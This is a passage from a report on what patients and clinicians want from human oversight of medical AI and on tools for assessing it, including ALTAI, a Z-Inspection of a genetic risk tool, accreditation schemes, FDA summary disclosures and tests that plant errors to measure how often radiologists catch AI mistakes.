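The largest international survey has a similar limitation. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries in 2023. The sample consisted of patients who were available and agreed to take part, so it doesn't represent their countries. When asked to assume that AI and physicians were equally accurate, 73% wanted the two to diagnose together, with the physician making the final decision. Under that assumption, human control doesn't reduce accuracy, so the answers can't show what patients would choose if a doctor's overrides led to more missed bleeds.

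Similarly, 70% preferred an AI system whose reasoning they could follow to a more accurate one whose reasoning they couldn't. The question didn't specify the difference in accuracy. Someone might accept one extra error in 1,000 cases to get an explanation, but not 50.

Wording can change the answers a great deal. Only 7% of the hospital patients surveyed in 43 countries wanted physicians to diagnose alone, but in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, a survey of 524 US adults, 63% put the most trust in a physician who relied only on their own expertise. The US survey asked about trust in complex cases and sampled a different population, so both results may be accurate. Only 8% of the US adults put the most trust in having AI diagnose first and a physician check the result, which is fairly close to how the CT tool works.

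Few respondents are likely to have known how often doctors miss AI errors, since 72% of those in the international survey said they had never heard of AI or knew little about it. But the public seems to suspect the problem. Among the American respondents, 81% were very or extremely concerned that future physicians might rely too heavily on AI. People can want a doctor's review while doubting that it will be careful, so a hospital that cites the wish for review to justify a quick sign-off is ignoring that doubt.

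### What clinicians want from AI agents

Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany about AI agents. Participants were more willing to hand over scheduling and paperwork than decisions that need clinical judgement, and they expected to remain responsible for whatever an agent did. Their workplaces didn't yet use such agents routinely, so their answers are mostly expectations, and a standard briefing on what agents do may have influenced those answers.

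One nurse liked the idea of an agent that coordinated the next steps in a patient's care, but wanted to know "what it has done and where things have been changed". Another wanted to know why the agent acted and what staff could do if they disagreed. A physician asked for clear limits on what it could do on its own.

Mache and colleagues infer from these answers and earlier research that overseers may need to see an agent's current state, the actions it has taken, its planned next step, and when it will stop or hand over to a person. An explanation of a single output doesn't provide this. Suppose the hospital's follow-up agent gives a good reason for booking a patient on Tuesday. The nurse may still not know that it has cancelled a scan and is about to message the family doctor that no scan is needed. If she can see the next step, she can stop the message instead of correcting it afterwards.

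The clinicians also pointed out that even if an agent does the paperwork, somebody has to check it. Several expected this to be tiring, and a count of hours saved would not include that strain. One nurse worried about being unable to stop thinking about work after a shift because the agent would still be running. A hospital that introduces an agent should therefore measure the time and strain of supervision, and decide who is responsible for the agent overnight.

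For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 American developers, implementers and clinicians and found no shared meaning of "agentic". Products that companies promote as autonomous operate under near-total human oversight. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that this confusion lets developers, hospitals and regulators each shift responsibility to someone else. A contract could avoid the problem by listing which actions the agent may take alone and which need a person's approval.

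### Making oversight a tolerable job

In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, twelve psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that had marked students' answers, then discussed the work. All had experience of marking tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most started by marking every answer again and comparing their marks with the AI's. They couldn't finish this way, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless.

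They then designed paper mock-ups of a better interface. Four needs came up:

- A clear role. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests, so that overseers wouldn't feel obliged to mark everything again. One group separated finding errors from fixing them.
- Knowledge of the AI system, including how confident it was in a mark and which parts of an answer had decided it.
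- A useful contribution. One participant enjoyed the task more than the rest of the group by looking for students whom the AI had wrongly failed. Another felt bad about taking marks away.
- Contact with other people. One group added a "Board of Shame" where overseers could share odd answers. Some also wanted a humanlike AI colleague, which the study warns may increase bias.

These are sensible ideas, and many would be easy to try, but the workshops did not test whether they help overseers find more errors. Some could lead overseers to find fewer. If overseers start with the marks in which the AI is least confident and run out of time, they will miss its confident mistakes. If they prefer restoring marks to removing them, they may leave undeserved ones in place.

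Redoing the AI's work can protect patients in medicine, whereas the participants considered it a mistake in marking because it used up the time the AI was supposed to save. A radiologist who reads every scan is redoing the CT tool's work, and this is how she finds the bleeds it missed. An interface that directed her only to doubtful scans would make her job more interesting but remove that protection. The hospital could instead have her keep reading every scan and make the work more bearable with breaks, a limit on the number of scans, and feedback on the bleeds she caught.

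### Different meanings of "trustworthy"

Patients often want to know who is responsible, whether a doctor has looked at the result, and where to complain. The German clinicians were more concerned with whether they could understand the system and stop it. Developers tend to test technical performance. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite an analysis in which 83% of evaluations of AI agents measured technical correctness and 30% assessed human-centred factors. A developer could therefore call a system trustworthy because it is 95% accurate, while a patient could accept that figure and still not trust the system because they don't know who is responsible for it.

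People can agree on a term but mean different things by it. Maas, Franssen and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment*, ran two Dutch focus groups with 22 clinical and AI professionals. "Human in the loop" was the solution that came up most often. A software developer may take that to mean a confirmation button, while a psychologist may take it to mean enough time to reread the whole case, so agreeing on the phrase doesn't settle how much review time the hospital has to pay for.

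Clinicians don't always know what patients want either. Those interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, a study about software that reads heart traces, thought patients wanted accurate systems and a clinician responsible for the outcome. The Australian survey suggests they were right about responsibility. They were unsure whether patients cared about explainability, but most patients in the international survey preferred it to extra accuracy.

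People's priorities also look different when nobody gives them a list of worries. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,514 Reddit posts about such concerns from medical communities. About 32% of the posts raised human oversight and 30% safety, but under 2% raised personally identifiable information. When Zhou and colleagues asked directly, 67% of their participants were concerned about how AI tools might use their health data. The groups differ, since the Reddit communities include clinicians and students. It is also easy to agree with a worry in a questionnaire, and people may care about privacy without posting about it.

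### A say in the design

People who use an AI system or live with its decisions should have a say in its design, even if a developer could guess what they want, because some design choices depend on values. When Busch and colleagues asked patients about diagnostic errors, 47% preferred an AI system that missed almost nothing but often gave false alarms, 36% preferred one that rarely gave false alarms but sometimes missed a diagnosis, and the rest chose a balance. Whoever sets the CT tool's threshold makes this choice for patients, and engineering skill alone doesn't qualify anyone to make it.

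Goisauf and colleagues recommend involving all relevant groups at every stage, from the first idea to routine use. They also draw on research critical of the assumption that people distrust technology because they don't understand it. Developers who make this assumption will explain their product to patients when they should be asking whether patients want it.

The main objection is that consultation often changes little. A hospital can invite patients to a meeting after it has signed the contract, when only the wording of the leaflet is undecided, and then cite the meeting as evidence of public support. Even a genuine consultation can leave patients little to decide. Cavalier and colleagues asked members of the Duke panel to rank five ways of disclosing AI in messages, and the most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". Staff had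 written all five options, and the ranking didn't cover whether doctors should use the software at all. The most popular wording also overstates the doctor's role if the AI wrote the message and the doctor only approved it.

It is also hard to show that participation improves care. Community members helped design the chatbot in the Chinese trial, but the trial did not compare it with one designed without them, so their involvement may not explain the gain in health awareness.

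If participation is a requirement in its own right, a hospital shouldn't have to prove such a benefit first, but it should have to show that people could influence the decision. It could consult patients and staff before it buys a tool, tell them which choices are still open (including not buying it), and publish what it changed and which requests it refused. It also has to choose participants carefully. In the Pew survey, White adults were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want to know about AI in diagnosis, scans and lab results. A panel drawn mostly from one group could therefore express a clear preference that many of the hospital's other patients don't share.

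## Tools for assessing whether a system meets the principles

Consultation can establish what patients and staff want from an AI system. To find out whether the system delivers it or meets the principles in a guideline, a hospital needs an assessment tool, such as a checklist, an audit method, a standard or a reporting guideline. These tools examine different things, so passing one is weak evidence that a system would pass another.

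| Type of tool | What it examines | Who completes it | Evidence it demands | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment list | A system and the procedures around it | The organisation's own staff | Their answers | Staff believe that the right procedures exist |
| Facilitated expert assessment | A system in its expected setting | Experts from several fields, with the developers | Documents, designs and support for the developers' claims | The experts found few serious problems |
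| Documentation template | The plan for overseeing a system | Developers, deployers or auditors | A written description | The plan has no obvious gaps |
| Reporting guideline | The published account of a study | The researchers | Each required detail, somewhere in the paper | Readers can judge the study for themselves |
| Management standard or accreditation | An organisation's handling of AI | Outside reviewers | Policies, records and evidence of monitoring | The organisation has suitable processes |

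None of these results shows that patients fare better.

### A checklist for an organisation's own staff

In 2020 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI), which turns the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI into questions. The group recommends that developers, data scientists, lawyers, managers, buyers and the staff who will use the system answer them together. The questions on human agency and oversight include whether overseers have had specific training, whether the system has a stop button or similar procedure, and whether the organisation has procedures against over-reliance on the system.

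A hospital could answer yes to all three questions for the CT tool based only on an off switch and a short training video, without finding out how often radiologists accept false alarms. The expert group acknowledges in a disclaimer that assessing a system with ALTAI does not guarantee that it meets the seven requirements.

An online version of the assessment list converts the answers into a diagram with a score for each requirement, and gives recommendations. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, point out that users can't see how much each question contributes to the scores. The expert group wants organisations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before answering the questions, but skipping this step does not change the scores.

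Low scores don't always lead to useful changes. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) used ALTAI to assess software that estimates a person's age from dental X-rays. Human agency and oversight scored lowest of the seven requirements. The developers responded by adding a disclaimer affirming their respect for human autonomy, which gives users no new way to spot or correct a wrong estimate. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* also reports a relatively low score for oversight, but the online tool produced no recommendations for improving it.

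ALTAI is most useful early in a project, when a question nobody had thought of can still change the design. It is also free and quick, which matters to a small company. Lekadir and colleagues note that it covers AI in general, not the particular risks of medicine, so a hospital would have to add its own questions about risks such as missed diagnoses.

### An expert assessment of a genetic risk tool

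In a Z-Inspection, experts from several fields examine a system together and question its developers. In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues applied the method to XPRS, a research tool from Seoul National University that explains a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes.

The risk score itself, called a polygenic risk score, adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. If a person carries *x* copies of a variant (0, 1 or 2) and each copy has a weight *b*, then

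score = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃ + …

XPRS uses a method called SHAP to calculate how much each variant and gene contributes to the difference between a person's score and the average score. Because the score is a simple sum, a variant's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's number of copies and the average number. If a variant has a weight of 0.1 and people carry 0.6 copies on average, its contribution for someone with two copies is 0.1 × (2 − 0.6) = 0.14. XPRS displays these contributions in charts so a doctor can show a patient which genes raise the score most.

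The assessment went through five steps:

1. The team described scenarios in which doctors might use XPRS. It treated the developers' statements about the tool as claims that needed evidence.
2. The experts split into three groups, covering ethics, law and human rights (seven people), medicine (five) and technology (two). The groups worked separately so that they would not bias one another.
3. Each group listed the problems it saw in its own words, then shared a draft with the whole team for comment.
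4. The groups matched each problem to the principles and requirements in the European guidelines, which gave lawyers, doctors and engineers a common vocabulary.
5. They made recommendations for the design.

Most basically, the medical group found that the developers had not specified which decision the score should support. A doctor who sees a high score could order more glucose tests, prescribe a drug or recommend exercise, and nobody can weigh the tool's benefits against its burdens without knowing which of these decisions it is meant to inform. The group also worried that doctors would struggle to use charts of genes and variants in a short consultation. The developers had trained the tool on Korean and Japanese data, so its results could mislead people of other ancestries. XPRS might also use more genetic data than it needs, which the developers could check by recalculating its accuracy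 with fewer variants.

The technical group wanted XPRS to show its confidence and to warn doctors when a patient falls outside the range of the training data. It also proposed that doctors stop using the tool if its accuracy drops below a medically acceptable level, but did not set that level. The group judged XPRS not yet ready for clinical use. The ethics group asked how people could refuse to learn their genetic risk, and warned that insurers or employers might misuse the scores.

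The ethics group also tried HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights. To save time, it had ChatGPT draft the first risk analysis. The draft raised some points that the group had missed, but it needed substantial corrections, and it was difficult to discuss because no member could explain its reasoning. The group was there to assess how people can check plausible AI output that they did not produce, and it had the same problem with the draft.

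Beuthan and colleagues place XPRS, a tool that predicts disease, under point 5(b) of Annex III to the EU AI Act. This appears to be a mistake, because point 5(b) covers credit scoring. XPRS would more likely count as high-risk as a medical device.

The assessment led the developers to treat explanations as a main design goal instead of an extra feature, and the team now plans to study whether explanations improve users' understanding, confidence and decisions. Beuthan and colleagues report no specific change to XPRS and no measured benefit. Two members of the medical group, Na Yeon Kim and Seunggeun Lee, had also created the tool. Their knowledge must have helped, but their involvement makes the assessment less independent than one by outsiders.

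These results are better than a disclaimer. The experts asked whether a doctor could use XPRS's explanation feature, whereas a checklist would probably have recorded only that the feature exists. The assessment took a series of meetings among 16 people, which few hospitals could arrange for every tool they buy.

### A template for the oversight plan

The framework by Gaube and colleagues includes a template for describing how people will oversee a system. The first part covers the task, the AI system, its users and the organisation. The second covers the oversight work, the people and software that carry it out, and the rules that govern it. The third sets out how overseers will monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene. An organisation completes the second and third parts separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight.

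Filling in the template can expose gaps in oversight. When Gaube and colleagues tried it on a hiring system, they found that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. They also applied it to air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and report that in every case it helped clarify who was responsible and what support those responsible needed.

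For the CT tool, one box in the template would contain the name of whoever can suspend the tool at night. If the only person with that authority works office hours, the hospital has found a serious fault without running an experiment. But the template has no pass mark, and a hospital can write a convincing entry for a safeguard that doesn't work. For example, it can write "The radiologist reviews every flag" even if each review takes two seconds. Good answers also require people who know the clinical work, the software and the rules, so a manager who completes the form alone may miss the same problems as before.

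### Reporting guidelines for research

To judge a tool from published research, a hospital needs to know what the researchers did. Reporting guidelines list the details a paper should include. The three main ones for medical AI are TRIPOD+AI, for studies that develop or test a prediction model; DECIDE-AI, for small, early evaluations with real clinicians and patients; and CONSORT-AI, for randomised trials. Under CONSORT-AI, for example, a paper on the CT tool should identify the software version and explain how the tool's output contributed to decisions. It should also report any analysis of the tool's errors, or justify the lack of one.

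Researchers fill in the checklist, and journals may require it with the manuscript. A complete checklist doesn't mean that the tool is good. A trial could satisfy every item while showing that the tool harms patients, and the guideline would have served its purpose because readers could see the harm. Lekadir and colleagues also note that these guidelines standardise reporting and do not set out best practices for developing or deploying AI.

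### Certificates for organisations

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct problems. An outside body can then certify that the organisation has done so. The maker of the CT tool could earn a certificate for choosing its threshold carefully, even if that threshold missed too many bleeds.

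*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for AI auditors, links the standard to reliability but separates whether a system performs correctly from whether it fails safely. A certificate can blur these two questions, which need different audits with different methods. A hospital could test the CT tool's sensitivity thoroughly without checking what happens to the queue when the software crashes.

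American hospitals can choose from several new schemes. The Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, first issued non-binding guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. Its subjects include governance, privacy, data security, safety reporting and bias, according to Yoo, Ratican and colleagues in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. The commission has since launched a voluntary certification. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, its standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, and transparency and training. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the programme does not certify individual products.

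In July 2026 Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. A patient there can reasonably infer that someone is responsible for monitoring AI tools, but not that any particular tool is accurate. The certificate may also mean different things in different places. Olsen (2026) reports that the commission designed it for providers ranging from major health systems to small rural clinics. That flexibility lets small providers take part, but monitoring at a rural clinic may consist of one person using a spreadsheet.

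Other accreditors have followed. URAC awarded its first healthcare AI accreditations to three companies in August, as Pennic (2026) reports in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*. Jeffries (2026) reported on 2 December, in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, that the American College of Radiology will evaluate how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027. This program most closely matches the CT example. A specialist body could ask for local sensitivity figures, which a general reviewer might not know how to interpret.

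### What the FDA's public summaries disclose

Buyers comparing products in the United States can read the summary that the FDA publishes for each device it authorises. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, checked summaries of AI devices from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on the six FUTURE-AI principles. They searched them for relevant words, then read the passages to separate real evidence from passing mentions. They also read summaries that contained none of the words, in case companies had used different terms.

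The study retrieved 1,105 reports, excluded 586 that contained no relevant evidence, and analysed the other 519. Its percentages are out of those 519. The last column below gives percentages out of all 1,105, assuming the 586 were correctly excluded.

| Principle | Example of evidence that counted | Share of the 519 | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Tests with noisy or varied data | 57.6% | 27% |
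| Universality | Tests at several hospitals | 33.5% | 16% |
| Usability | Tests with clinicians | 26.2% | 12% |
| Fairness | Results for different groups of patients | 25.0% | 12% |
| Traceability | Logs or a record of the model's origins | 8.3% | 4% |
| Explainability | Highlighted regions on an image | 3.5% | 2% |

No report had evidence for all six principles, and only three had it for five. According to the paper's abstract, nearly a quarter of the reports (128 of 519) had no evidence. Counting the 586 excluded reports as also having none raises the share to 714 of 1,105, or about 65%.

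The threshold for inclusion was low. One comparison between men and women could count as evidence of fairness, even if it showed that the device worked badly for women. The box that the CT tool draws around a suspected bleed would count towards explainability.

Salih and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, not how good the devices are. Companies also send the FDA confidential documents, which may contain the tests missing from the summaries. A device whose summary omits fairness could still work equally well for everyone. The FDA has never required companies to organise their summaries around FUTURE-AI. FUTURE-AI's lead author, Karim Lekadir, also co-wrote the audit.

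A buyer can't use evidence that stays in a confidential file. Salih and colleagues cite an earlier review of 692 devices in which only 3.6% of summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the test data. A hospital with many minority patients would have to ask the company for these figures or test the device itself.

Among the 519 reports, the share with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, while the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. Later reports were no more likely to cover at least three principles. But this comparison leaves out the 586 excluded reports, so it can't show whether companies have become more likely to disclose anything. Salih and colleagues recommend that every summary include a standard section on trustworthiness, which would make products easier to compare and missing information easier to notice.

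### Testing overseers with planted errors

Human oversight is the hardest requirement to assess from documents. Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act. An auditor can check that a process exists, for instance that overseers have been trained and told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. Or researchers can observe overseers at work and measure how often they catch wrong outputs and override correct ones.

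Process checks are cheap and repeatable, and their results are hard to dispute. They can also reveal faults that an experiment would miss, such as a night shift without an authorised overseer. But auditors can always keep adding details to check, from an overseer's qualifications to the maximum length of a shift, and a completed checklist doesn't show that anyone notices errors.

For the CT tool, a hospital could measure oversight by adding old scans with known diagnoses to the radiologists' normal work. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether screeners notice. Suppose the hospital adds 400 old scans over a year, 100 on which the tool was wrong and 300 on which it was right. Reading them would take about 67 hours at ten minutes each. If radiologists correct 60 of the 100 errors, the hospital can estimate their true catch rate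 to within about 10 percentage points. If they wrongly override 12 of the 300 correct outputs, their true rate of wrongful overrides is probably between 2% and 7%.

That range includes the break-even rate of 3.2% from the earlier example, so the test can't show whether oversight reduces total errors. With ten radiologists, each would see only about ten of the errors, so the hospital could judge the team but not individual radiologists. That is also a good reason to promise staff that nobody will use the results for discipline.

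The hospital should use the tool's own past errors, including bleeds that it missed, because radiologists will catch nearly all crude invented mistakes, such as a box drawn outside the skull. Oversight is most likely to fail on a busy night, but a test scan flagged on such a night would go to the top of the queue and delay real patients. The hospital could simulate a busy night in a training room instead, although radiologists would know that no patient was at risk.

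Langer and colleagues identify several problems that better planning can't fully solve:

- Some requirements have no agreed right answer. An overseer can't reliably catch unfair decisions if experts disagree about which measure of fairness to use.
- Psychological requirements, such as awareness of automation bias, are difficult to turn into a test.
- Results may not apply elsewhere. A study of radiologists says little about people who review loan applications.
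- Nobody knows how often to repeat a test. A software update or a change of staff could make last year's result obsolete.
- Experiments need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, whom many small companies can't afford.

There is no official pass mark either, because the standard that might set one is delayed. Langer and colleagues warn that without clear standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify it afterwards as the best possible. A hospital can guard against this by writing down an acceptable catch rate before it runs the test.

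They suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would miss the most worrying case, in which a system clearly passes the checklist but its overseers catch almost no errors. Choosing the method by the stakes would be safer. Every high-risk system could have the checklist, which is cheap, and those that rely on people to prevent serious harm could also have a test with planted errors. The provider could run the first of these tests before sale, because Article 14 makes it responsible for a design that people can oversee, and each hospital could run a smaller one with its own staff.

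### Whether assessors agree

An assessment is worth little if its result depends on who carried it out. I found no figures on how often assessors agree when they use ALTAI, Z-Inspection or the new hospital certificates. Salih and colleagues had seven researchers, who settled difficult cases at weekly meetings, but the paper doesn't report how often the researchers agreed before the meetings.

Studies of related assessments suggest that agreement between assessors depends on what they are asked to judge. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers scored how thoroughly reports on AI models covered topics such as bias and privacy. Pairs of volunteers gave the same score in 333 of 390 cases (85%). In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security measures from 0 to 3, giving the same rating in 18 of 30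 cases and coming within one point of each other in 29. They disagreed mostly when a document described a measure but they found no direct evidence of it, such as a file or an automatic check. An auditor of the CT tool would face the same difficulty with a written policy that radiologists review every flag.

Agreement was much worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), in which three experts rated the safety of AI in mental health. Every measure of a single expert's reliability fell below 0.40, the paper's cutoff for poor reliability on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. The lowest was 0.087, for whether the AI kept to proper boundaries and gave suitable disclaimers.

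Averaging more opinions helps, but slowly. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* similar raters has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Averaging the ratings of three experts raises reliability from 0.087 to only about 0.22. A hospital would need about 16 experts to reach 0.60, the level described as good in the study. An average could also hide the reason for the disagreement. These experts differed systematically because they held different views about what AI should do in mental health care. A panel split in this way should publish both opinions so that the hospital knows it is choosing between values.

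The three studies used different scales and kinds of raters, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But they fit a plausible pattern in which people agree more readily about whether a report covers a subject than about whether a system behaves well. If so, the easiest assessments to standardise are also the least informative. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two auditors can both believe the same false policy.

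### Whether passing prevents harm

An assessment should also predict outcomes that matter to patients. A brief search found no study of whether systems or hospitals that pass any of these assessments later cause less harm, although one may exist. The *Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* lists a related problem, whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to, for which its makers have not yet developed an audit.

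Incident reports would be a poor way to find out whether certified hospitals have fewer harmful AI errors. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes how ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, has extended its reporting network to AI because data on AI failures are scarce. But careful hospitals may report more of their errors. Suppose a certified hospital has 10 harmful AI errors a year and reports six, while an uncertified one has 20 and reports four. The certified hospital would file 50% more reports despite having half as many errors.

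A direct comparison of outcomes has a different problem, because well-run hospitals are more likely to apply for a certificate. Their patients might do better even if certification achieved nothing. An accreditor could avoid this by accepting a group of applicants, choosing at random which to assess first, and comparing missed diagnoses at those hospitals with missed diagnoses at the hospitals still waiting.

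The American College of Radiology could try this with its ten pilot sites, but it would need more sites to get a clear answer. Suppose each site sees 200 brain bleeds a year, and radiologists using AI miss 5% of them. With five sites in each group, a one-year study would have only about a 60% chance of detecting a fall to 3%, and less after allowing for differences between hospitals. The pilot could at least establish a consistent way to count missed bleeds across sites, which a larger study would need before it began.
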